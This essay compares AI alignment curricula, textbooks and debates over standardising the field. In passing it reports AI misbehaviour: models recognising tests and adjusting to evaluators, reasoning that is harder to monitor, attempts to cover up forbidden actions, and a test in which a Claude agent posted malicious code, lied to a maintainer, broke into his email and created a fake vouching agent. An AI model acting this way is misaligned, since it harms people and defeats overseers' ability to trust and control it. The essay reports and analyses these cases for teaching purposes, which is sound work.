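Universities have mostly let each teacher decide what an alignment course should contain. Before teaching Harvard's first course on AI safety in 2025, the computer scientist Boaz Barak asked an online forum for ideas. In *Call for suggestions*, he listed many ways AI could go wrong, from malfunction and bias to arms races and loss of control, and hoped to learn from software security, aviation, drug safety and nuclear arms control. Some researchers replied by proposing their own topics. The first year's schedule included a session on attacks on AI that drew on software security, but no lecture on aviation or drug safety.

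Other courses also reflect their teachers' research. Aaron Roth, who works on game theory and learning theory, teaches a course at the University of Pennsylvania that draws heavily on both. Scott Niekum, who works on robot learning, spends much of a course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst on how machines learn from demonstrations and rewards. Most of these teachers trained in another field, as did the first university teachers of nuclear engineering.

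### Five courses compared

To see how much such courses share, one can list the topics in their published outlines. The comparison below uses five:

- Harvard's CS 2881, from the 2025 schedule in Barak (2025), in *AI Safety*, and the topics of its autumn 2026 lectures
- Penn's CIS 7000, as outlined by Roth, in *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*
- UMass's CS 690S, from spring 2026, as outlined by Niekum (2026), in *AI Alignment*
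- a University of Toronto course, from the Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026)
- BlueDot's technical teaching, which includes the current *Technical AI Safety* and an older alignment course that a Toronto student group, TAISI (2025), copied almost unchanged

| Topic | Harvard | Penn | UMass | Toronto | BlueDot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with human feedback | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
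| Interpretability (studying a model's inner workings) | yes | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Attacks on models, and defences | yes | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Overseeing AI more capable than its overseers | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown) | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Deception and scheming | yes | – | yes | – | – |
| Reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) | yes | – | yes | – | – |
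| Forecasts and self-improving AI | yes | – | – | yes | – |
| Governance and regulation | yes | – | – | – | yes |
| Competition and cooperation between AIs | – | yes | – | yes | – |
| Voting and social choice | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Calibration (matching stated odds to results) | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Economic effects | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Cyber and biological risk | yes | – | – | – | – |

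Of the 14 topics, only training with human feedback appears in all five courses. Three more appear in four courses, and four appear in only one. The UMass and Toronto courses share five topics, while the Harvard and Penn courses share one.

These counts are rough. The sample is only five courses, all in English and four from North American universities, and all from teachers who chose to publish detailed outlines. Combining two versions of the Harvard and BlueDot courses makes the overlap look larger. The counts also depend on how one divides the topics. Testing, for example, has no row because BlueDot gives it a whole unit while other teachers spread it across several lectures.

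A "yes" can also mean very different amounts of teaching. Niekum's course has 23 lectures after the introduction. The first 16 are mostly about how agents learn from demonstrations, rewards and feedback, and only one of the 23 is about interpretability. Toronto's course spends two of its ten weeks of lectures on interpretability. Niekum assigns no textbook and tells students that the course does not adhere to "any particular definition of alignment".

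### What the shared topic contains

Harvard's 2025 reading list and Penn's 2026 list have at least three papers in common, all on training with human feedback. These papers are probably part of alignment's canon, if it has one. In the first, from 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people to choose the better of two short clips. Ouyang and colleagues used a similar method in 2022 to make a language model follow instructions. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip one of that method's steps.

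The skipped step is training a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. It gives answer A a score *a* and answer B a score *b*, and assumes that

chance of preferring A = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 is a formula that uses the scores of two answers to predict which one a person will prefer. If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula gives A a 73 percent chance of being preferred. Developers adjust the scores until the predictions fit people's choices, then train the main model to produce high-scoring answers. The *Conclusion* of an online Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences describes the formula as the mathematical backbone of the subject. Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula but adjusted the main model directly, without fitting scores first.

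Barak assigned the papers for a lecture on how companies train modern language models. Roth uses them to introduce a different problem, which is that people disagree. Suppose three people rank three answers:

| Person | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can represent this, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. If a developer fits the formula to these choices, all three answers get the same score. The reward model then predicts that each answer in a pair has a 50 percent chance of being preferred, although two thirds of the people prefer the same one.

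Penn students then study Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. They also read *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (Conitzer et al., 2024), which argues that voting theory offers tools for handling such conflicts. Northwestern has a whole course on this material, *Preference Aggregation for AI Alignment*, and the *Aggregation* chapter of the Stanford textbook includes plans for four lectures. But a student at Harvard could learn to train a reward model without being taught about the problem.

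### How quickly the courses change

BlueDot's AGI strategy course, which covers AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, relies on very recent texts. AI Safety Montréal lists 27 core readings for the version it is teaching in late 2026. Of the 25 with dates, 12 are from 2026 and eight from 2025. The first unit includes a case study of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Few subjects add an event to a syllabus within five months, but students have little assurance that these texts will still seem important in two years.

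BlueDot's older alignment teaching has also shifted from making the case for the field towards teaching methods. According to *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, an early version spent about half of its eight weeks on the motivation for the field and the arguments behind it. The 2025 version that TAISI copied spent one week introducing language models and one introducing alignment, then five on methods and technical approaches to governance.

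Harvard's course changed in its second year. Nicholas Carlini, of the AI company Anthropic, lectured in 2025 on attacks that make models misbehave and in September 2026 on models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's chief economist gave the economics lecture in 2025, and the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones gave it in 2026.

Some introductory courses have been more stable. The 2024 and 2025 schedules for an introductory AI safety course at Stanford open with the same four topics in the same order. The spring 2026 version of *AI Safety Fundamentals*, a curriculum from the student group MIT AI Alignment, has a session called "Transformative AI and Current Trajectory". The summer 2026 version renames the session "Trends & Timelines" but keeps its description.

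Both MIT versions also keep an older distinction between *outer alignment* (giving a system the right goal) and *inner alignment* (making sure it learns that goal). Neither term appears in the Penn, UMass or Toronto outlines, though those courses cover some of the same problems under other names. Someone who moves from a student group to a university course may therefore have to learn a new set of terms.

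Guest lecturers can matter as much as readings. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* describes a class of about 70 students that relied heavily on guests. The 2025 schedule names ten guests. Four worked for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Google DeepMind, and the other two came from the research organisations Redwood Research and Apollo Research. They could describe work that outsiders seldom see, but none came from a university or a government.

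Barak also works part time at OpenAI, which the course page discloses as a potential conflict of interest. Barak promised to discuss models from several companies and told students they could raise concerns with Harvard's administration. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak was still unsure about the arrangement. Students get a teacher who knows how a leading company trains its models, and the disclosure lets them judge the lectures with that in mind, but they may find it harder to notice what a company employee leaves out.

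### Two textbooks and a survey

No alignment textbook is yet as well known in its field as Glasstone and Edlund's was in nuclear engineering. Iowa State could ask for "the Glasstone and Edlund level" in 1960 because everyone in nuclear engineering knew the book.

The best-known candidate for a textbook is *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety. It came out in print in 2024 and is free online. According to *Self study*, a directory of learning materials, the book borrows concepts from existing fields. Its chapter on safety engineering covers redundancy, separation of duties, least privilege and defence in depth, which a nuclear or security engineer would recognise. Later chapters apply economics, game theory and moral philosophy. The book gives less space to the details of training a model than the university courses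 do.

The *AI Safety Atlas* is an online textbook from the French non-profit Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA. It is closer to BlueDot's courses, with separate chapters on evaluations, scalable oversight and interpretability. Its chapters on specification and goal misgeneralisation correspond roughly to the problems of outer and inner alignment.

*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, by Ji and colleagues, is written for researchers and divides alignment work into two parts. *Forward alignment* means training a system to be aligned, through feedback and through methods that keep its behaviour reliable in unfamiliar situations. *Backward alignment* means checking the result and governing its use. What people learn from this then informs the training of the next system. The survey lists robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality as the four aims of alignment.

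| Text | Main divisions | Revision | Use in teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | Societal-scale risks, safety, and ethics and society | Print edition in 2024, with a free online version | Suggested reading at Toronto, and the basis of the Center's own online course |
| *AI Safety Atlas* | Capabilities, risks, strategies and governance, then five technical chapters | Online, so editors can revise one chapter at a time | Courses in Paris and short residential programmes |
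| Ji and colleagues | Forward and backward alignment | Several versions since October 2023 | On neither Toronto's suggested readings nor Harvard's 2025 list |

The three texts place governance differently. The survey by Ji and colleagues treats it as part of alignment. Hendrycks puts it with ethics and society, apart from the chapters on safety, and the *Atlas* introduces it before most of the technical material. Hendrycks also says much more than the survey about how bridges and power stations fail.

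Teachers seem to borrow from one another's courses at least as readily as from these books. The Fields Institute recommends Hendrycks's book and one short course's curriculum, and it links to lecture notes from Toronto, Cornell and Harvard. A new teacher can assemble a course from such notes in a few weeks, and a common canon could develop this way without anyone writing a standard textbook.

### Degrees, journals and standards

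Universities have begun to give alignment a permanent place, but usually a small one. The University of Chicago's master's degree in applied AI, whose first students arrive in autumn 2027, will require a course called "AI security, safety and governance". University of Chicago News' *UChicago launches new master's degree in applied AI* (2026) lists it as one of four core courses, which students take along with five electives. Because the course covers three subjects, the teacher could spend most of the time on data protection and hardly mention alignment.

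Most other courses are optional. Northwestern's course on preference aggregation counts as a technical elective. *AI Safety* (Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping, 2026) describes a six-credit, master's-level course of lectures and exercises at the University of Tübingen in Germany. *AI Safety and Alignment* (Barez, 2025) describes a five-day course at Oxford.

A course's number is a small but useful sign of whether the course is permanent. UMass Amherst uses numbers beginning with 690 for special topics that it might not repeat. UMass Amherst's *Trustworthy & Responsible AI* (2026), a course on privacy, security and other risks, has moved from CS 690F to a regular number, COMPSCI 684. Niekum's alignment course ran again in autumn 2026, according to UMass Amherst's *AI Alignment* (2026), but was still numbered CS 690S.

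Britain has gone further at doctoral level. Since 2019 the government has funded a doctoral training centre in "safe and trusted" AI at King's College London and Imperial College, and it later funded another at York. The first grew out of logic-based AI and the second out of safety engineering for machines such as driverless cars, so their students may know little about language models with hidden goals.

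Alignment researchers publish mainly at conferences. Northwestern's readings come mostly from three large machine learning conferences since 2023, and Harvard's 2025 list mixes conference papers with company reports and blog posts. The field also has some meetings of its own, including the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which began in 2025. Alignment depends much less on any one journal than early bioethics did, which soon had the *Hastings Center Report*.

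Formal standards cover AI security and AI governance better than they cover alignment. The NSA's new Cyber AI designation for universities is about security, and the International Association of Privacy Professionals has offered compliance officers and others a certificate in AI governance since 2024. Neither requires studying how to give an AI the right goals.

### Catastrophic risks and present harms

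Teachers disagree most visibly about which risks to cover. BlueDot told applicants to *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, an older AI Safety Fundamentals course, that it would focus on catastrophic risks from future systems and would not cover every AI risk and ethical concern. BlueDot added that many of the same methods could help with other problems.

The April version of a Georgia Tech syllabus for autumn 2026, *AI Ethics & Policy* (Biddle, 2026), listed privacy harms, human rights violations, injustice, alienation and, "according to some", human extinction. By August, Biddle had removed alienation and extinction and added threats to democracy. The new list ends with "and others", so the class may still discuss extinction, but a student choosing a course from the August description would see only the present harms.

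In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority) and existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community" with great influence on what counts as a danger. They studied how this community forms and spreads its ideas through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In their account, the community's recruitment and research strengthen each other, and members take its assumptions into companies, universities and government.

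The study is qualitative, so it can describe how ideas spread but cannot measure how much of the field holds them. Ahmed and colleagues also chose places where the community is most active, which would make it look more unified than a survey of all safety researchers might. The origin of an idea also doesn't show whether it is true. The study is more useful as a warning to teachers that a course that gets its readings, facilitators and guest speakers from one community can easily present that community's assumptions as common ground.

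In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe a much broader field. They systematically reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found many on practical problems in existing systems, such as resisting attacks and explaining decisions. They think that equating AI safety with existential risk drives away researchers with other motives, misleads the public, and makes people who doubt the extreme predictions resist sensible precautions.

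Their method favours that result, because much of the writing on existential risk has appeared on forums and in reports and preprints, which a review of mostly peer-reviewed papers will miss. Ahmed and colleagues searched those sources, so the two studies are compatible. A teacher who takes readings from journals will see a different subject from one who takes them from forums.

A third study, *Mind the Gap!*, measured the split between safety and ethics by looking at who writes papers together. It covered 6,442 papers from 12 major conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 percent of collaborations were within either safety or ethics, and about 5 percent of papers provided over 85 percent of the links between the two.

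The 80 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many collaborations would fall within a camp by chance. If people chose co-authors at random, the share would be half with camps of equal size, and 68 percent (0.8² + 0.2²) if one camp had 80 percent of the researchers. The second result is not so far from what the study found. People also tend to write with colleagues in their own laboratory, whatever they think of the other camp. The concentration of links is more worrying, because the two groups could lose much of their contact if a few people left.

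Part of the disagreement is about the terms "alignment" and "safety". A 2022 Princeton lecture defined alignment as mostly excluding malicious use and systems that simply lack ability. Under that definition, an alignment course may reasonably leave out deepfakes, but the omission is harder to justify in a course called "AI safety". Harvard now covers cyber and biological risks in a course with both terms in its title.

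### Today's models or general theory

CoRe Safe AI, Vincent Conitzer's centre at Carnegie Mellon, argues for theory partly from the field's history. Early work either tried to make the machines of the time safe, such as the first driverless cars, or studied abstract agents that did not exist yet. Language models then gave researchers real systems to experiment on, and that success could draw attention away from future problems.

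Conitzer argues in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety* that training with human feedback works only if people can judge what an AI has done. Asking humans to judge the decisions of a vastly more capable system might be like asking a dog whether its family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog has useful opinions about dinner, but cannot understand the choice between countries even after the move. Students will not come across this problem if their class studies only assistants whose answers people can check.

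Theory can also produce results about any system, present or future. Conitzer and colleagues proved that an assistant cannot have all three of these properties:

1. It helps well-meaning people as much as possible.
2. It does not help ill-meaning people as much as possible.
3. Its advice does not depend on who is asking.

Suppose someone asks how a coworker might try to upset them, so that they can prepare. The most helpful answer is a full list of tactics. Someone who wants to upset a coworker can send the same message, and if the advice does not depend on who is asking, they get the same list, which is also what they need. Better training cannot remove this conflict. A developer has to give up some helpfulness, accept some misuse, or let the assistant learn about its users, which reduces their privacy.

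People who prefer to study current models reply that theory often rests on assumptions nobody can check. The comparison with a dog, for instance, may be wrong because people can use other AI systems to help them judge. Barak describes Harvard's course as a "tasting menu" and worries that students learn less when classes become too philosophical and include too little hands-on work. Each lecture in 2025 was supposed to include an experiment by a group of students, such as giving a model an impossible task to see whether it would lie.

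*About This Course* answers the complaint about assumptions well. The first half of that 2024 course used idealised models of very powerful systems, and the second half covered techniques for language models. Real systems will differ from the idealised ones, but students can state exactly how an ideal planner would behave, then change an assumption and check whether the conclusion still holds. Stanford's *Aligning Superintelligence* similarly emphasises turning ideas into formal statements.

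In the same slides, Conitzer also asks whether researchers move "a bit too easily" between theories of abstract superintelligence and today's language models. A theorem about a perfect planner may not apply to a chatbot, and seeing a chatbot behave well is only weak evidence that such a planner would. Courses that cover both approaches, as Toronto's does, need to teach students to check whether results from one apply to the other.

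Some courses start from neither. The schedule of *Embodied Artificial Intelligence Safety*, a course on robots and other physical systems, begins with control theory and filters that override dangerous actions. In Stanford's *How to make a moral agent*, students read Adam Smith on sympathy and David Hume on whether reason can motivate anyone. Both courses are about getting machines to behave well, but their material is so different that taking one would not prepare a student for an exam in the other.

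### Technical and institutional solutions

Even a perfect training method would not settle whose wishes an AI should follow or who should check that it does. Some teachers treat these as questions for law and politics. At Stanford, staff from law, political science and computer science jointly teach a course on AI governance, for which law students write a research paper of at least 25 pages. The UMass outline, by contrast, has one lecture on AI risks and none on regulation.

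At Penn, Roth teaches students to analyse institutions mathematically. One topic is whether competition between AI companies could protect users even if no company's AI is fully aligned with them. Suppose a doctor consults several AI systems, each of which favours its own maker's drugs. Roth and colleagues have shown that, under certain conditions, the doctor can do almost as well as with a perfectly aligned adviser, as long as some mixture of the systems' interests comes close to the doctor's own. The result does not hold if every system is biased in the same direction. If all the makers gain from more prescriptions, for example, competition will not produce an adviser that recommends exercise. A regulator might then still have to act, and students cannot learn how from the theorem alone.

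*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that methods based on human preferences dominate both the theory and the practice of alignment, and that people's preferences are a poor guide to what they value. It proposes instead aligning each AI with standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people affected. An AI tutor, for instance, might refuse to write a pupil's essay even if the pupil would prefer that it did. Training on people's preferences is the only topic that all five syllabuses include, which supports the paper's claim that such methods dominate.

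Engineers can reply that negotiated standards do not train a model by themselves, because someone still has to turn "act as a good tutor" into examples or scores. That person will probably ask people which of two answers better fits the standard, which would bring back the same formula with a different question. The proposal changes who writes the question, and that is a matter for schools, parents and governments as well as engineers.

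Princeton's seminar *AI Safety & Alignment* covers training methods, accountability and governance. Most classes consist of a short lecture followed by student debates, which count for 35 percent of the grade.

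## Whether alignment is being standardised too early

The worry that alignment courses are settling too early rests on four premises:

1. Alignment teaching is converging on the same content.
2. Standards set early in a field tend to persist.
3. What teachers would fix in place now is wrong, or covers only part of the problem.
4. Keeping the content open costs less than fixing it.

The argument needs all four claims to be true. If courses are not converging, there is little to prevent, and if their content is right, its persistence is a benefit. There is good evidence that today's content is partial, but nobody has measured the disadvantages of an open syllabus.

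### Convergence and persistence

The short courses are converging. Groups that have never met teach from BlueDot's readings and ARENA's exercises. *How educational courses help build fields*, an essay by one of BlueDot's founders, recommends courses partly because they get everyone "singing from the same hymn sheet". University courses vary much more. Training with human feedback was the only topic in all five outlines compared earlier, so a student is more likely to be taught a standard version of alignment in a short course than in a degree.

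In the older fields, early choices lasted longest when an outside body wrote them into its rules. Muehlhauser notes that the first American laws and court decisions on bioethics still have an outsized effect. Bioethicists have probably become more varied, and many are now utilitarians, though few of the founders were. No accreditor yet makes alignment courses follow a list like the NSA's, so teachers who dislike a syllabus can drop it. That could change quickly, because one funder supplies about half of the field's philanthropic money and could require grant recipients to follow such a list.

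The content of an alignment course can still change easily. BlueDot, for example, dropped its unit on agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goals and agency are. In the comments on the founder's essay, one reader wanted to build a separate course on such conceptual questions, but expected that choosing the material would be "a massive challenge". The reader still thought the decision was reasonable, because theory is less pressing if powerful AI is coming soon and most beginners would gain little from a week on it.

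This is evidence against the premise that early content persists, but it also shows how a popular course can narrow a field even without a rule about what to teach. Thousands of people take BlueDot's courses, and some who would have been good at agent foundations may now never hear of it.

### Research aims that changed within a year

Four of the five outlines include interpretability, and its aims have recently changed. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on understanding neural networks completely, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

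One reason is that an existing safety method may be getting weaker. Researchers can catch some misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team therefore wants better tools for inspecting a model's internal activity directly. The team also has real incidents to investigate, including attacks on other people's computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

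Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could work on directly, with experiments to measure progress. A course designed in 2024 around the older aim would have prepared students for work that two leading teams no longer put first.

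The older aim may still have been a good one. Lindsey explains the change mostly by what safety work needs now, which doesn't show whether full understanding was achievable. A commenter replying to the DeepMind post on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers, objected that choosing research for its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries. The commenter pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. If that is right, a syllabus built around the new priorities would be partial too.

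The one topic that all five outlines share, training with human feedback, is also in doubt. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the method, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called it a "temporary band-aid, not a cure" at a series of public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. They object that it rewards a model for answers people like, which is different from making sure that the model pursues the goals people intended. Students should still learn the method, because companies use it, but they also need to learn why one of its inventors does not trust it to last.

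Conitzer's doubts are more basic. At a workshop in December 2025 he asked whether researchers were thinking about alignment "the right way", and whether it helps to think of AI systems as agents at all. If it doesn't help, teachers will have to rework much of the theory they now teach.

So there is strong evidence that the content is incomplete and weaker evidence that it is wrong. Incomplete content is easier to repair. Glasstone and Edlund left accidents out of their reactor textbook, but they were right about neutrons, and later teachers could add fault trees without discarding the physics. The formula for predicting people's preferences may also prove correct but incomplete. To show that a syllabus is harmfully locked in, critics must also identify a specific alternative that people had reason to think was better, and for most of alignment nobody has one yet. That is a good reason not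 to write the present content into rules, but a poor reason to discard it.

### The case for agreeing early

People entering alignment have already had to manage without shared basics. According to the BlueDot founder's essay, the usual advice to newcomers around 2020 was to read everything on the Alignment Forum and talk to researchers. Everyone had to build their own picture of the field from scratch, and beginners could not tell important posts from half-finished ideas. Asking researchers for help favoured confident people and took up the researchers' time. At a reading group in Cambridge, newcomers came, could not follow the discussion and left, while experienced members kept explaining the same concepts.

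The course that grew out of that group attracted 230 applicants the first time it was open online. Some people in the field thought it unnecessary because serious newcomers could teach themselves. The founder agrees that people willing to do that were plausibly the most likely to become good researchers, but says that even they lose time making their own curriculum, and that a field eventually needs more people than those who will teach themselves. ARENA's students estimated that its course had roughly halved the time they needed to learn the material.

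Shared basics also help people judge one another's work. An employer can ask every applicant about the same ideas, and a reviewer can expect a paper to answer well-known objections. People in the field regularly told BlueDot's staff that the course had improved conversations in job interviews at leading alignment organisations, although satisfied employers were probably more likely to comment than dissatisfied ones.

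Alignment research may have too few standards. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers for signs of good practice. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its main claim. The sample was small and only one person coded it, but independent checking is probably still uncommon. If a quarter of all alignment papers had such checks, a random sample of ten would include none of them only about 6 percent of the time (0.75¹⁰).

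If teachers leave a syllabus open, somebody else may fill it. When Purdue explained in 2008 why it had left the NSA's programme, a reader commented on CERIAS's site that most colleges organised their teaching around the ten domains used by ISC2, a body that certifies security workers. He thought the ten domains were incomplete, but academics had not agreed on anything better. American doctors had also left ethics to individual conscience, and outsiders wrote the textbook. If alignment teachers don't write a common curriculum, a company or a government agency may write one for them.

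An early list of problems can also help unite a scattered field. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* named five, which *Mind the Gap!* lists as harmful side effects, reward hacking, overseeing AI when human judgement is scarce or inadequate, exploring safely, and coping with unfamiliar conditions. Reward hacking and oversight are still on university syllabuses ten years later. The list lasted partly because it did not specify solutions, so researchers who disagreed about methods could all use it.

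*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is similarly broad. It sorts research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening after release. Its contributors hoped that competing countries and companies would find areas where cooperation was in everyone's interest. A year later, specialists were still using different definitions of alignment, so people can evidently agree on broad categories of research before they agree on definitions.

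However, researchers can seem to share a goal when they do not. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) calls this an "illusion of consensus". It recommends supporting several goals and approaches at once, partly because a field might otherwise rule some out arbitrarily or too soon.

Most of the benefits of early agreement come from sharing material, which teachers can do without making the material hard to change. A common reading list saves newcomers just as much time even if its editors replace a third of it every year. Judging competence is the exception, because employers cannot easily compare people who passed very different versions of an exam. The premise that openness has fewer drawbacks than early agreement is therefore plausible for readings and exercises but doubtful for qualifications.

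### Where the older fields are a poor guide

Alignment changes faster than the older fields did. Nuclear engineering and computer security each took about twenty years to go from being taught regularly to being established in universities. Lindsey's team now plans much of its work 6 to 18 months ahead, so an undergraduate could see its priorities change several times before graduating. An alignment syllabus may therefore go out of date faster than syllabuses in the older fields did. A bad one may also be corrected sooner, since teachers who rewrite their lectures every year have more chances to fix mistakes.

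Companies also hold much of the knowledge, and no single body can release it as the Atomic Energy Commission could. The findings about unwritten reasoning, for example, come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests of their own models. Professors can teach these findings, but they cannot fully investigate them without access to the models' internals.

Researchers in the older fields could see some of their failures, such as melted reactor cores and bank losses from cash machines. Alignment researchers have to show that something will not happen, often in systems more capable than any they have tested. Navaie compares this with aviation, where designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but points out that alignment has no comparable record of past failures to calculate from.

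Testing gives only limited evidence that an AI is safe. To be 95 percent confident that an AI fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, a tester needs about 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure. That calculation assumes that the AI behaves the same way in tests as in use. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano said in Toronto that AI systems can recognise tests and already adjust to what they believe the evaluator wants. If so, even a million successful tests might reveal little about how the system behaves in use. It also becomes harder to tell whether a course has taught people to make AI safer.

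The founders of the older subjects also never had to consider that machines might soon do their graduates' work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AI researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each one a single fault to reduce in another model, such as deception or flattery. Each searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and used the test scores to improve the method. For comparison, 28 experienced people had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same tests.

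The best AI-made methods beat the human ones. They also worked on a test the AI researchers had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting from human ideas did not improve the results. But public tests could already measure all ten faults. Chen and colleagues contrast these faults with tasks where people cannot easily judge success, such as overseeing AI more capable than its overseers.

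A syllabus that spends a term teaching students to improve scores on existing tests trains them in something AI already does better. Deciding what to test and noticing when a good score is misleading will probably stay useful for longer. If an accreditor had listed alignment skills in 2024, it might easily have given more weight to improving scores.

### A three-year warning and a four-year degree

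Christiano began his first Toronto lecture, on 9 November (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures 2026*, 2026), by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (quoted in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026).

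A week later, in an interview (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development did not slow. He put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. These are personal judgements, though he has led alignment research at OpenAI and worked on AI safety for the US government.

Universities work on a different timescale. The table shows when people would finish if they started in September 2027, a normal start date for a new course.

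| Training | Usual length | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| Short course like ARENA's | 5 weeks | October 2027 |
| Research fellowship like MATS | 10–12 weeks | December 2027 |
| Master's degree | 1–2 years | 2028 or 2029 |
| American bachelor's degree | 4 years | 2031 |
| Doctorate | 4–6 years | 2031–33 |

Christiano's three years end in November 2029. By then a new bachelor's programme would have no graduates, and it could not yet apply for approval under rules like the NSA's, which usually require a programme to have run for three years. If Christiano is right, accreditation will come too late to do much good or harm, and the short courses matter most.

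Other experts are less alarmed, at least about today's systems. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on careful reflection over what an average person would want. But he was assessing his employer's model, he wrote before the incidents of 2026, and he remained very worried about future systems. His view gives teachers a reason to use present models as study material without assuming that later ones will behave as well.

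Three years is enough time for universities to retrain people who already know something relevant. A one-term course, also open to officials, could teach final-year students and doctoral researchers in statistics, security or machine learning to check companies' safety claims. Christiano told Patel that risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough for anyone to notice when things were going wrong, so people with these skills would have work to do immediately.

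Even with a short deadline, there is a case for teaching more than the most promising approach. In Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Suppose three approaches each have a 40 percent chance of working. If their chances are independent, at least one works with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent. If all three depend on the same assumption, the chance may be little better than 40 percent. The two backup pumps had the same problem, and researchers who all learned from the same readings are more likely to share a mistake. Developers would also have to recognise which approach had worked.

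If the field has decades rather than years, it is worth creating degrees, textbooks and permanent posts, and protecting them from early rules. Teachers do not know how long they have. Christiano himself thinks a takeover in the next year is less likely than not, so neglecting students who will graduate in 2031 would be a mistake too.

### What teachers and funders could do

**Each part of a curriculum could have its own revision date.** The BlueDot founder advises course designers not to worry about getting everything right the first time, and to keep updating the material as they collect feedback. Britain's CyBOK already lets its editors revise one area of security at a time. An alignment course could review its unit on monitoring written reasoning every year and its unit on preference formulas every five years. At each review, anyone who wanted to keep old material would have to give a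 reason. Frequent revision takes up teachers' time, however. If a qualification depends on the curriculum, every change may also require other colleges to redo their paperwork, as happens with the NSA's list.

Courses could teach one case through rival approaches. A suitable case is the incident Christiano described in Toronto, from the UK AI Security Institute's testing of Claude. An agent trying to complete a challenge posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent lied to them, broke into their email and created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code.

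Students could first ask whether training had rewarded the agent for succeeding by any means. They could then ask what examining its internal activity might show about why it lied, the kind of question Lindsey's team investigates. A security engineer would ask why an agent under test could reach real people's accounts, and a lawyer would ask who should have told the maintainer.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) describes another disagreement that students could apply to the case. People who think of intelligence as one general capacity tend to look for methods that would align any system, while those who think it takes many forms prefer to test each system in its own setting. The history of cash machines supports teaching several views, because designers who thought mainly about skilled attacks on encryption missed thefts by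 bank clerks. But teaching four approaches to one incident leaves students less time to practise any of them, and Barak already worries that Harvard's students learn less when practical work gives way to discussion.

**Accrediting the process before the content.** Navaie proposes a code for alignment research that lets researchers choose their own topics and methods. Its principles include reporting failures as well as successes, matching claims to evidence, and commissioning at least one independent attempt to break any major safety claim. Reviewers score work from 0 to 2 on each principle. In a trial on eight papers, agreement between scorers was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

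The code is for papers, but a course could adopt the same habits, for example by having each group of students try to break another group's result. An accreditor could then check that this happens without deciding which topics count as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini have shown how contested that boundary is. The training of nuclear plant operators is the best precedent. Hospital ethics committees are a warning, because hospitals met a rule about process while many advisers had little training or practice. Independent checks also take time and computing. If only one laboratory adopts the code, it may publish more slowly than its rivals, which is why Navaie treats adoption as a problem for many institutions to solve together.

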